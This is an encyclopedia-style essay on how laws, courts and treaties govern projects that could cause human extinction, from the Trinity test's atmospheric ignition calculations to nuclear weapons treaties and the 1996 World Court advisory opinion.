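# Governance of technologies whose possible outcomes include human extinction

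## Why ordinary regulation struggles with projects that could end human life

A few scientific and technical projects might kill every human being, though the possibility is usually remote and nearly always disputed. Governing them means using laws, court orders, funding rules, treaties and informal pressure to make the developer (the scientists, company, laboratory or state carrying out the project) change the work or stop it. Seven cases date from the 1940s to the present: the first atomic bomb test; nuclear weapons; recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms; particle colliders, which smash subatomic particles together at very high energy; influenza viruses engineered in the laboratory; mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life; and superintelligent AI, which would surpass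 people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Governments regulate dangerous activities largely by trial and error. When an airliner crashes, investigators look for the cause, the regulator rewrites the rules, and a court makes those responsible compensate the families, so later aircraft are safer. This works only if there are survivors and enough small failures to study, which may not be the case for a project that could kill everyone.

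### Extinction and global catastrophe

Extinction risk is the chance that a project or technology leads to the death of all humans, whereas a global catastrophe is worldwide harm that humanity survives. In 2022, the US Congress separated the two ideas in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, which defines an "existential risk" as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction and a "global catastrophic risk" as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilization at the global scale. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) instead uses a numerical threshold, counting any risk that could plausibly kill a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today.

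Many researchers use "existential risk" more broadly than Congress does, to include a permanent loss of humanity's potential for a desirable future. Cremer and Kemp object that a definition based on lost value ties the whole field to one group's values. Congress's narrower meaning is more workable for law, because a legislature can forbid something that would kill everyone without first agreeing on what a desirable future looks like.

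There is a large gap between a catastrophe that kills billions and one that causes extinction. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the varied environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025, *Extinction of the human species*). ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocks the sunlight, but they think a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Other modellers expect less soot and a milder outcome. Geography also makes extinction less likely. *No Place to Hide*, a 2026 review of regional resilience, found Australia resilient to the widest range of disasters, though no place was resilient to all of them. The review covered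 threats such as nuclear war, asteroids, eruptions and pandemics, but not mirror bacteria or superintelligent AI, against which remoteness might offer much less protection.

### Three routes to harm

An experiment can itself cause the harm people fear, as some worried the first atomic bomb test and particle colliders might. Anyone who wants to prevent that harm has to act before the experiment starts.

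A product can also escape its makers' control, as could happen with engineered viruses, organisms carrying recombinant DNA, mirror bacteria or superintelligent AI. The danger outlasts the experiment because the product can spread or act by itself, and the danger may grow as more laboratories learn to make such products. There may be time between creation and disaster when containment and inspection could help.

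The harm can also be deliberate, most obviously when someone uses a nuclear weapon. Engineering standards help prevent accidental launches, but they can't stop a leader who means to fire.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg's *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* sorts these risks more finely, by how many people it takes to trigger a disaster and whether they foresaw or intended the harm. An "unseen" risk comes from a small group that does not know its new activity is dangerous. An "accident" risk comes from a small group that foresaw the harm but did not intend it. "Malicious" risks come from small groups that want widespread damage, and "conflict" risks from large numbers of people who do deliberate harm, as in war. One technology can fall into several of these categories. A pathogen can leak from a laboratory or a terrorist can release it, and a nuclear war can start from a faulty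 warning system or a deliberate decision.

The same paper describes three layers of defence: preventing a disaster, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough that some people survive and rebuild. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues usually recommend spending on all three. But response and resilience would not help if an experiment destroyed the planet, so safety would depend entirely on prevention.

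### Why the usual tools weaken

Without trial and error, regulators also lose the past failures from which they estimate probabilities. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that the events they now have to assess are extremely rare or have never happened, and that several dangers may interact. Experts therefore rely on judgement, and they disagree widely. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of extinction from engineered pandemics over the coming century as high as 1 in 30, while two other researchers called it "extremely low". In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. Many research leaders consider such an outcome highly unlikely.

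*Safeguarding the Far Future* (Arvidsson, 2023), a doctoral thesis on the collider controversy, describes another difficulty for a regulator or judge who tries to settle such a dispute. If only a small community of experts understands the science, the outside reviewer depends on the people whose work is under review. If nobody can quantify the risk, the reviewer may feel obliged to dismiss the complaint as speculative. This perversely favours the developer most where the least is known.

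Fear of blame normally deters some dangerous conduct that rules cannot prevent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues regard the fear of being found culpable as an important incentive to avoid dangerous activities, but they add that it often tempts people to conceal a danger, which makes things worse. A developer also has little reason to fear being sued for causing human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

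Scientists, companies and states gain discoveries, profits and weapons from these projects, but the risk falls on everyone, including people in countries that had no say and generations who do not yet exist. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report the argument that a few countries, mainly in the Global North, produce the risks of nuclear arsenals and advanced AI, while people worldwide bear them. National regulators each answer to one electorate, and a country that stops a project alone gives up the benefit but keeps most of the risk if its rivals carry on.

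International law has not closed this gap. In the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, governments promised to cooperate in developing further law on liability for environmental damage beyond their borders, which implies that existing law fell short. Rhodes and Kemp found no central body with the power to coordinate responses to global catastrophic risks, or even to watch for them.

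### Expected deaths

One way to compare a tiny chance of an enormous loss with more familiar dangers is to calculate expected deaths: the probability of an outcome multiplied by the number of people it would kill. For a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive, the sum is

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths.

The expected number of deaths is an average, not a forecast of how many people will die. Only two outcomes are possible: either nobody dies, which is by far the more likely, or everyone does.

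In 2002, the physicist Adrian Kent calculated the expected deaths from an American collider in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. One group of physicists had calculated that the chance of the collider destroying the Earth was below 2 in 100 million, and had called that limit safe. Kent multiplied the limit by the 6 billion people then alive, which gave 120 expected deaths at that limit. He thought the authorities would clearly not have approved a collider that was certain to kill exactly 120 people. He also argued that the gamble is at least as bad as the certainty, because people are normally averse to risk, which is why they buy insurance at prices that favour the insurer.

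Álvaro de Rújula, who led a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. The multiplication is sound, though his objection has some merit as a complaint about the probability. The figure of 2 in 100 million was an upper limit, not an estimate, and Kent himself stressed that the true risk is zero if current physics is right. But anyone who offers an upper limit as sufficient reassurance by itself should be willing to accept a risk as high as that limit.

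Kent found that nobody seemed to have seriously considered how small a risk of extinction would be acceptable. He tried to derive a limit from British policy on radioactive waste, which did not tolerate a risk above one in a million per year of killing a handful of people. Scaled up to the whole population, the same standard requires the yearly risk of extinction to be well below 1 in 10^15. Counting future people lowers the limit further. If 10 billion people at a time, each living a century, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years, extinction would mean the loss of 10^17 lives, ten million times the number alive at any moment, and the limit would fall to 1 in 10^22.

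People disagree about the moral question of whether to count future people. *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a study of public attitudes, describes the view that extinction is bad mainly because of the people it kills, and so is not much worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone. Anyone who holds this view will reject the last step of Kent's calculation, and Kent did not claim to know which side most people would take.

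Several people involved in collider policy discussed a far looser standard, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial extinction risk if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an industry killing 10,000 unwilling people a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that far more die of natural causes. Kent's argument seems right to me only if the extra risk is avoidable, and the risk from a physics experiment always is.

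### Cost-benefit analysis and the precautionary principle

Cost-benefit analysis puts a money value on each possible result, weights it by its probability, and recommends going ahead if the benefits exceed the costs. The American judge Richard Posner defended this approach in his 2004 book, *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. *The Big One*, a review of the book by Parson (2007), reports that Posner thought the method could usefully assess asteroid impacts, accelerator disasters, climate change and bioterrorism. Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. A hostile review in Mises Daily took this figure as proof that the whole method was absurd.

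In a cost-benefit analysis, the probability of extinction is less reliable than the price assigned to it, though the price is easier to criticize. If extinction is priced at $600 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of it has an expected cost of $600 million, so a project worth $1 billion should go ahead. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected cost is $6 billion and the same project should stop. Experts on engineered pandemics and AI disagree about such probabilities by much more than a factor of ten. An analyst can therefore get either answer by choosing which expert to believe, and the precise result makes that choice hard to notice.

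The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, whose work the American Economic Association summarised, argue that conventional cost-benefit analysis can also break down for global disasters, because the threat of one catastrophe changes how much society will pay to avoid another. Posner, too, thought the method needed modifying. According to the notice for one of his lectures, Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, he was to explain how.

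The precautionary principle holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious harm. Its standard wording, in the 1992 United Nations declaration, is fairly mild. It applies to "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment and calls only for cost-effective measures. Stronger versions require the developer to prove that a project is safe.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes the best objection to those stronger versions, that they lead "in no directions at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against taking risks forbids them all. Banning work on a dangerous virus may prevent a leak, but it may also leave doctors less ready for a natural outbreak. The objection is strong in that case but much weaker for a collider, since nobody dies if physicists never build one. The principle can therefore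 still guide a decision when the gravest danger lies on only one side, provided that people agree the danger is credible. Almost any new activity can be linked to some imaginable catastrophe, and the principle gives no way to decide which catastrophes deserve attention.

### Who can apply pressure, and with what

Pressure on a developer comes from four sources. Regulators can write and enforce rules, usually under powers from a legislature. Courts can hear complaints and issue orders. The public can vote, protest and lobby. Reputational pressure is the harm a developer suffers if it loses the good opinion of staff, peers, investors, customers or the public, and it can work where no law applies.

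A safety review, the mildest of the formal tools, is a written assessment of whether a project could cause the feared harm. Funding conditions are rules that a researcher must follow to receive or keep a grant. A licence is official permission to do work that would otherwise be illegal. A moratorium is a voluntary or mandatory pause in work until the developer or someone else meets a stated condition. A prohibition is a lasting legal ban on developing, holding or using something.

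Courts have two main tools, injunctions and liability. An injunction orders someone to do or stop doing something, and a court can issue one before any harm occurs. Liability is the duty to pay for harm, normally after it has occurred.

Treaties with similar aims can differ greatly in strength. Rhodes and Kemp compare the conventions that ban chemical and biological weapons. The body overseeing the chemical ban had around 500 staff, an annual budget of about €70 million and a system of inspections, while the biological ban had a support unit of three people and no inspections.

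### Standing in US courts

Anyone who asks a US federal court to stop a project must first have standing, which is the right to bring the case. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) sets out a test in three parts:

1. Injury: the plaintiff has suffered or imminently faces a harm that is concrete and personal, not "conjectural" or "hypothetical".
2. Causation: the harm is traceable to the conduct that the plaintiff is challenging.
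3. Redress: a favourable ruling is likely, and not merely imaginable, to remedy the harm.

Judges can apply the injury requirement strictly. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, conservation groups wanted federal agencies to consult wildlife officials about projects that the United States helped to fund abroad. Two members swore that they had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return to see crocodiles, elephants and leopards, but neither had definite plans. The Supreme Court held that "some day" intentions did not amount to an imminent injury. It also held that Congress could not let just anyone sue simply to make the government obey the law. In 2024 the Court turned away opponents of the abortion drug mifepristone on similar grounds. The National Law Review's *SCOTUS Update* explains that the injury requirement screens out people who have only general objections to a policy.

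The fact that everybody would share the injury does not by itself prevent a person from suing over extinction. The U.S. Supreme Court has distinguished a general grievance about government from a concrete injury that many people suffer, as in a mass fraud, and a plaintiff's own death is about as concrete as an injury gets. It is harder to show that the injury is imminent, because a plaintiff has to persuade a judge that a remote and disputed possibility is more than conjecture before the court will hear the dispute about how likely it is. The plaintiff must also show that a ruling would help, which is difficult when the project is abroad or has several backers. In *Lujan*, four justices doubted that a ruling would help the animals, partly because the American agency was paying less than 10% of the cost of the Sri Lankan project.

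## The first atomic bomb test, 1942 to 1946

The Manhattan Project, a secret American programme with British help, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Its scientists exploded the first one in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test called Trinity. The bomb worked by fission, in which neutrons split heavy atomic nuclei and release energy. In 1942, some of the same scientists had asked whether the heat of such an explosion might start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in the surrounding air. If the fusion released enough energy to sustain itself, it could spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone.

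### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a few theorists at Berkeley, California, to work out how a bomb would behave. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, 1961), the official record of Los Alamos, lists nine people at the meeting. They spent much of their time on Edward Teller's idea of using the heat of a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which later became the hydrogen bomb. Teller then asked whether the same heat could ignite the nitrogen in the air.

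Hans Bethe, who had worked out the fusion reactions that power stars, took up the problem. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they rarely fuse unless they collide at very high speed. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, reported in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and thought that Teller was soon convinced. Serber (1992), in *The Los Alamos Primer*, remembered the question being open for only a few hours. In a later retelling by Los Alamos National Laboratory, Bethe returned after one hour and said "rubbish".

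Oppenheimer took the danger of igniting the air seriously enough to travel halfway across the country by train to discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton, at Compton's holiday home in Michigan. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton later wrote that both men thought more experiments were needed to confirm that the air would not ignite. But by the time of the Trinity test, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the reassurance that the air would not ignite rested on theory.

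Bethe said that Oppenheimer accepted his objection on returning from Michigan, and that Teller later had Emil Konopinski do a much fuller calculation at Los Alamos. Meanwhile, a document sent to Washington had mentioned the worry. Serber complained that every so often someone there noticed it and sent the question back to the scientists. He blamed Oppenheimer for mentioning the matter and Compton for not keeping quiet about it. These queries were about as close as the project came to outside scrutiny, and they went to the people whose work was in question.

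Before the test, Enrico Fermi, another of the project's leading physicists, jokingly offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe told Horgan that the possibility never crossed his mind that day, because he was worrying about a component he had helped to design. James Conant, a chemist and senior administrator of the project, thought for an instant that the atmosphere had ignited, because the flash lasted so much longer than he expected.

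### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to a summary in the science magazine Nautilus, Compton had decided that the project should go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and the scientists' estimate met that limit. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Buck also reported Compton's view that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

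Three in a million would have been a generous limit for a man who felt that way. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected deaths at the limit come to

0.000003 × 2,300,000,000 = 6,900.

The yearly limit that Kent later derived from British policy on radioactive waste was more than three billion times stricter.

Compton probably never had a calculated probability. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of ignition. He added in the interview with Horgan that Compton had seen neither Konopinski's calculations nor Bethe's own. The surviving calculations compare two rates of energy flow and do not give a probability. Deriving one would have required an estimate of how likely the physics was to be mistaken, and there is no sign that anybody made one. Later historical accounts give the number little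 weight. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, and Wiescher and Langanke both describe Compton's part in the episode without mentioning it. Compton may have told Buck how small the risk would need to be, and she may have taken that for a calculated result.

### The physics of LA-602

The fullest surviving calculation is LA-602, a report by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin that stayed secret until 1979. It dates from August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, so it is not a record of exactly what the scientists knew when they exploded the first bomb. However, Hawkins, who finished his history in the same month, describes a similar calculation from early in the project.

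Both calculations compare how fast burning air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it. The gain comes from fusion. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the most worrying result is a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), with a release of 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). These particles strike other nuclei and heat them, which could cause more fusion.

The loss comes from radiation. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, and the electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to these X-rays that they escape from the burning region, and their energy can no longer heat the nitrogen. LA-602 expresses the balance as a safety factor:

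safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production.

If the factor is above 1 at every temperature, the fire goes out.

Konopinski and his colleagues did not know the true rate of fusion, so they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV and that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse. In one version of the calculation, they applied the second assumption even to slow collisions, in which electrical repulsion would normally keep the nuclei apart.

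Physicists often state very high temperatures in MeV, and 1 MeV is about 12 billion degrees. In the early calculation that Hawkins describes, losses exceeded gains by a factor of 60 at 3 MeV. That temperature is a hundred times higher than the scientists expected in burning deuterium, and a fission bomb is cooler still. LA-602 extended the calculation to higher temperatures, where the safety factor falls to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. The three physicists called this disquieting.

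They had two further reasons for confidence. One was the amount of air a bomb would have to heat. An alpha particle from the reaction travels about 57 metres through air, so a much smaller fireball would lose its energy as the particles escaped. Heating a sphere of air with that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. The Trinity bomb contained a few kilograms, and the physicists thought at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy would be available to heat the air.

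The other reason applied to very large fireballs, where X-rays would collide with hot electrons on the way out and take still more energy from them. Bethe had already used this effect at Berkeley to argue against Teller's design for a hydrogen bomb. The abstract of LA-602 cites this additional loss to rule out a danger from much bigger bombs as well, although Wiescher and Langanke read the report as leaving that possibility open.

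The conclusion of LA-602 is more cautious than its abstract. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller allowed a remote possibility that the air could burn in a more complicated way than the one they had modelled. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do catastrophic harm worldwide, through ground shock and radioactive contamination. That would be a global catastrophe but not extinction. The United States had already exploded five atomic bombs by the time they wrote this, and they still thought further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

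### How far to trust the calculation

Ord points out that scientists use "conservative" in two opposite senses. Usually it means assuming that nothing dramatic will happen. When the stakes are high, it should mean assuming that things are more dangerous than they seem. LA-602 was conservative in the second sense, which is its main strength. An ordinary mistake in the fusion rate would probably not have changed the conclusion, because the physicists had set the rate so high.

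Later experiments confirmed them. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen, oxygen and similar nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, who helped make the measurements, recalled that for security reasons nobody told the physicists directly why the data mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion proved less likely than Teller's group had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and seawater with twenty times its actual share of deuterium.

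Exaggerating every known danger does not protect against a process that nobody has thought of. American scientists overlooked such a process in Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected energy only from lithium-6, but lithium-7 contributed more. Ord gives the predicted yield as 5 megatons and the actual yield as three times that, while other accounts put the ratio nearer two and a half. The explosion contaminated a much larger area than planned and caused an international incident.

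Castle Bravo does not show that the atmospheric calculation was wrong. The overlooked reaction took place in the bomb's lithium fuel, whereas air is mostly nitrogen and oxygen. The two calculations also had different aims. The Bravo team wanted the most accurate prediction of the yield, so an omission could easily make the answer too low. Teller's group wanted to know whether ignition was possible even under pessimistic assumptions, and the Oak Ridge measurements later confirmed that those assumptions were more dangerous than reality.

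The accident bears on how confident anyone could reasonably have been in 1945. Ord argues that the chance of a major error in such a calculation ought to be below 1%, yet the Bravo scientists made one even though they had worked on their problem for longer and knew more about fusion. Most errors in the ignition calculation would not have meant that the air would burn. But a team that could not rule out a 1% chance of a serious mistake could not use the calculation alone to promise odds of three in a million. Critics of particle colliders later expressed this problem as a formula.

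The atomic programmes had also made more elementary mistakes. For two years American scientists planned a uranium bomb that relied on slow neutrons and would have fizzled, until British scientists pointed this out. The British wrongly dismissed graphite as a material for reactors, and the Americans corrected them. German scientists made the same mistake and never learned of it. According to Ord, the necessary steps were not very difficult, but the teams had stopped checking their assumptions. People outside a team saw what its members had missed, which is a good argument for having had someone outside Los Alamos check the ignition problem.

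### The war and the missing reviewers

No outside body was responsible for checking the calculations, and Ord remarks that a typical academic paper gets more external review than they did. The Army ran the project until the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over in January 1947. Because the work was secret, hardly anyone outside the project knew of the danger, so the public could not seek an injunction, question candidates for office or write to newspapers about it.

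Hawkins writes that once enough explosive material was available, every month of delay "had to be counted as a loss to the war". The material was so scarce that the laboratory could run only one or two full tests, so it had to rely on theory for much of what engineers would normally learn by experiment.

Fear of a German bomb also weakened the case for stopping. If Teller's worry was correct, a secret German test could destroy the world just as easily as an American one. The Germans had a similar worry about fission. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction could be kept under control with certainty, and getting no final answer. Speer said Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of turning the Earth into a glowing star, though he sometimes joked about it. Germany surrendered two months before Trinity, which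 removed the choice Compton had described between Nazi rule and a risk to all humanity, but the war with Japan and the work on the bomb continued.

The scientists had no outside review, so they checked one another's work. Serber describes Teller arriving each morning at Berkeley with a new idea and Bethe proving overnight that it was wrong. This was a real test of the arguments, by two of the people best qualified to conduct it. The scientists took the possibility of extinction seriously enough to do the calculations, and they returned to the problem with more care at Los Alamos. But they also wanted the bomb to succeed, which in Ord's view left them open to motivated thinking. He suggests that the project could have appointed a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead, and a separate group of physicists to work on the problem without seeing the original group's answer. Both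 teams could have worked in secret and would have cost little compared with the whole project. They would not have resolved his other objection, that a single country arguably had no right to decide for everyone whether the checking was good enough.

After the war, Time reported, Bethe told the US Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that ignition of the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". Some scientists still questioned how the decision was being made. In March 1946, before the first underwater test, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that the argument for running even a slight risk of such a disaster looked very weak to an outsider. He mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that physicists had been careless. His letter reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, and the underwater test went ahead that July.

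## Nuclear weapons before the World Court and under treaty

By 1946 physicists had largely ruled out that one bomb could ignite the air, so the remaining danger was a war fought with many bombs. The nuclear states held about 70,000 warheads at the 1986 peak and still have more than 12,000, according to El Heraldo de Saltillo's *Arsenal nuclear mundial podría crecer por primera vez* (2026). The developers of nuclear weapons are governments. No regulator has authority over them, and an international court can normally hear a case against a state only if that state has consented.

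### From fallout to nuclear winter

In the 1950s, people who feared that nuclear war would end humanity mostly expected radiation to be the cause. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned in their 1955 manifesto that a war with many hydrogen bombs might bring "universal death". But fallout loses most of its radioactivity within weeks and comes down unevenly, so it seems unlikely to kill people everywhere.

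In 1983 scientists proposed another way that a nuclear war could harm people far from any target. Cities set on fire by nuclear explosions would send up soot. If the soot rose above the rain clouds, rain could not wash it out, and it might block sunlight for years. The land would cool and harvests would fail, which is known as nuclear winter. The cooling would begin within weeks, affect both hemispheres and be deepest two to three years after the war, according to *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter and the Food System*, an overview of the research. A group of biologists who considered the first climate calculations wrote that they could not exclude human extinction.

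The estimate of more than 5 billion deaths from a war between Russia and the United States assumes 150 million tonnes of soot and no international trade in food. Even then, about 3 billion people would remain alive. Places such as Australia and New Zealand, which have a lot of farmland for few people, would be the most likely to have survivors of the famine.

Scientists mainly disagree about the soot. In 2018 modellers at Los Alamos simulated a burning suburb and found that most of the smoke stayed too low to cause a long winter. Critics replied that a dense city contains far more fuel. Ross (2025) recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the US Congress asked for an independent assessment in 2021. The resulting National Academies report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), found major uncertainties at every step from the explosions to the effects on people,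 and it left out fallout. At the launch, the committee urged researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. That is sensible for most planning, but researchers have to study the extreme cases to learn whether a war could kill everybody.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 136 to 3, with 29 abstentions, to set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war (UN General Assembly, *Nuclear war effects and scientific research*, 2024). The panel has 21 members and is due to report in 2027 (UNODA, *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). It was still working when Pugwash published *The Effects of a Nuclear War* in November 2026.

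Most of the nuclear states did not support the UN panel on the effects of nuclear war. In the earlier committee vote, France, Russia and the United Kingdom were the only countries against, China voted in favour, and the other five nuclear states abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. In *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, the British ambassador, Riley, argued that the facts were long established and that a panel could not produce new evidence. The American report, published some months later, makes that hard to accept. Critics have a better argument in a remark by Masao Tomonaga, a panel member, doctor and survivor of the Nagasaki bomb. He told reporters that the panel hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", as Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha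 as deputy chair* reports. Existing research does not support so definite a claim, and he made it before the panel had done its work.

### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons came within months of the bombing of Hiroshima. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly unanimously passed its first resolution, which created a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons. That June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines, and send inspectors into all countries. Under his plan, no state could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

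Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, destroying existing bombs first and setting up controls afterwards. Baruch's plan was risky for the Soviet Union, which would have had to open its territory while only the Americans had bombs and knew how to build them. Gromyko's was risky for the Americans, who would have had to disarm before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb.

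The talks did not slow either country's programme. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands, that July. In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go further without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Historians still argue whether either government expected the other to accept.

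### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test in the Marshall Islands contaminated nearby islanders and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Over the next few years, scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and children's teeth. The chemist Linus Pauling gathered thousands of scientists' signatures against testing, and in 1961 tens of thousands of American women joined a one-day protest. They were mostly worried about cancer and birth defects, not extinction. Those harms were already occurring, and a parent could understand them without judging how likely war was.

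The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain observed a voluntary moratorium on testing from late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States soon followed. Negotiations for a complete ban stalled over inspections, because underground explosions could be mistaken for earthquakes and the Soviet Union would accept only a few visits a year. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments, and they settled for a partial ban that they could verify from a distance. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

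The treaty sharply reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Most of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests to date took place after the treaty, and nearly all of these later tests were underground. Public alarm had pushed the developers to remove the harm people could see, but they kept improving the weapons.

France and China did not sign. When Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 over its tests in the Pacific, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), often called the World Court, ordered France to avoid causing fallout on their territory until the case was decided. France denied that the Court had any authority, stayed away from the hearings and carried on testing. It then cancelled its general consent to be sued and announced that it would move its tests underground. In 1974 the Court held that there was nothing left to decide, a ruling that Alvarez-Jimenez calls "astonishing"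 in *The International Law Gaze*. The court order did not stop any tests, but the lawsuit and the protests around it may well have hastened France's move underground.

States agreed to a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1996. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and it currently lacks ratification by nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, according to América TeVé's *ONU destaca negativa de potencias nucleares a ratificar prohibición de ensayos*. Even so, countries have carried out fewer than a dozen tests in the past three decades. Informal restraint has worked surprisingly well, though the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

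### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It let the five states that had already tested a bomb (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons for the time being, while the other parties promised never to acquire any. In return, those other parties could use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and under Article VI all parties promised to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

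Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check whether countries are keeping their promise not to build bombs. A government declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the government's records. If material is missing, someone may have diverted it to a weapon. This method works poorly against a government that hides a whole programme, as Iraq did until its defeat in 1991. The agency later negotiated wider rights to visit undeclared sites, but each country has to accept them separately. No inspectors check whether the five nuclear states are disarming.

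In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s. There are nine today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is part of the reason the number is so low, as are American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own bombs.

The bargain is now under strain. Infobae's *La ONU pidió a EEUU y Rusia negociar un nuevo tratado nuclear* (2026) reports that inspectors left Iran after new American and Israeli attacks, and that the agency's head said in September 2026 that it had made no on-site checks there for more than six months. The treaty's review conference ended without agreement in May 2026, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Phát biểu đáng chú ý của Tổng Thư ký LHQ*. RTTNews' *Number Of Nuclear Warheads On The Rise, UN Chief Warns* (2026) notes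 that the previous two had also failed.

### The 1996 advisory opinion

Campaigners used the UN General Assembly to bring the nuclear states' conduct before the ICJ without those states' consent. The Assembly may ask the Court for a non-binding advisory opinion on any legal question. The Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) describes how the World Court Project, a coalition of lawyers, doctors and peace groups, promoted the idea. In December 1994 the Assembly asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". Some states urged the Court not to answer, but it voted 13 to 1 to do so.

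In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges of the International Court of Justice agreed that no rule specifically authorises nuclear weapons, but held that a state does not need such permission. They therefore looked for a prohibition. Old treaties against poisoned weapons did not apply, because states had always understood them to cover weapons that mainly poison or asphyxiate. Biological and chemical weapons had their own bans. The treaties on nuclear weapons restricted who could have them and where states could place or test them, and some regional agreements ruled out using them against particular countries, but none amounted to a general ban.

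The Court also found no prohibition in custom, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and believe they must do. No state had used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Opponents took this as evidence of a legal duty not to use them, while the nuclear states replied that the need had not arisen. The Court thought too many states still relied on deterrence, the threat of nuclear retaliation, for such a duty to exist.

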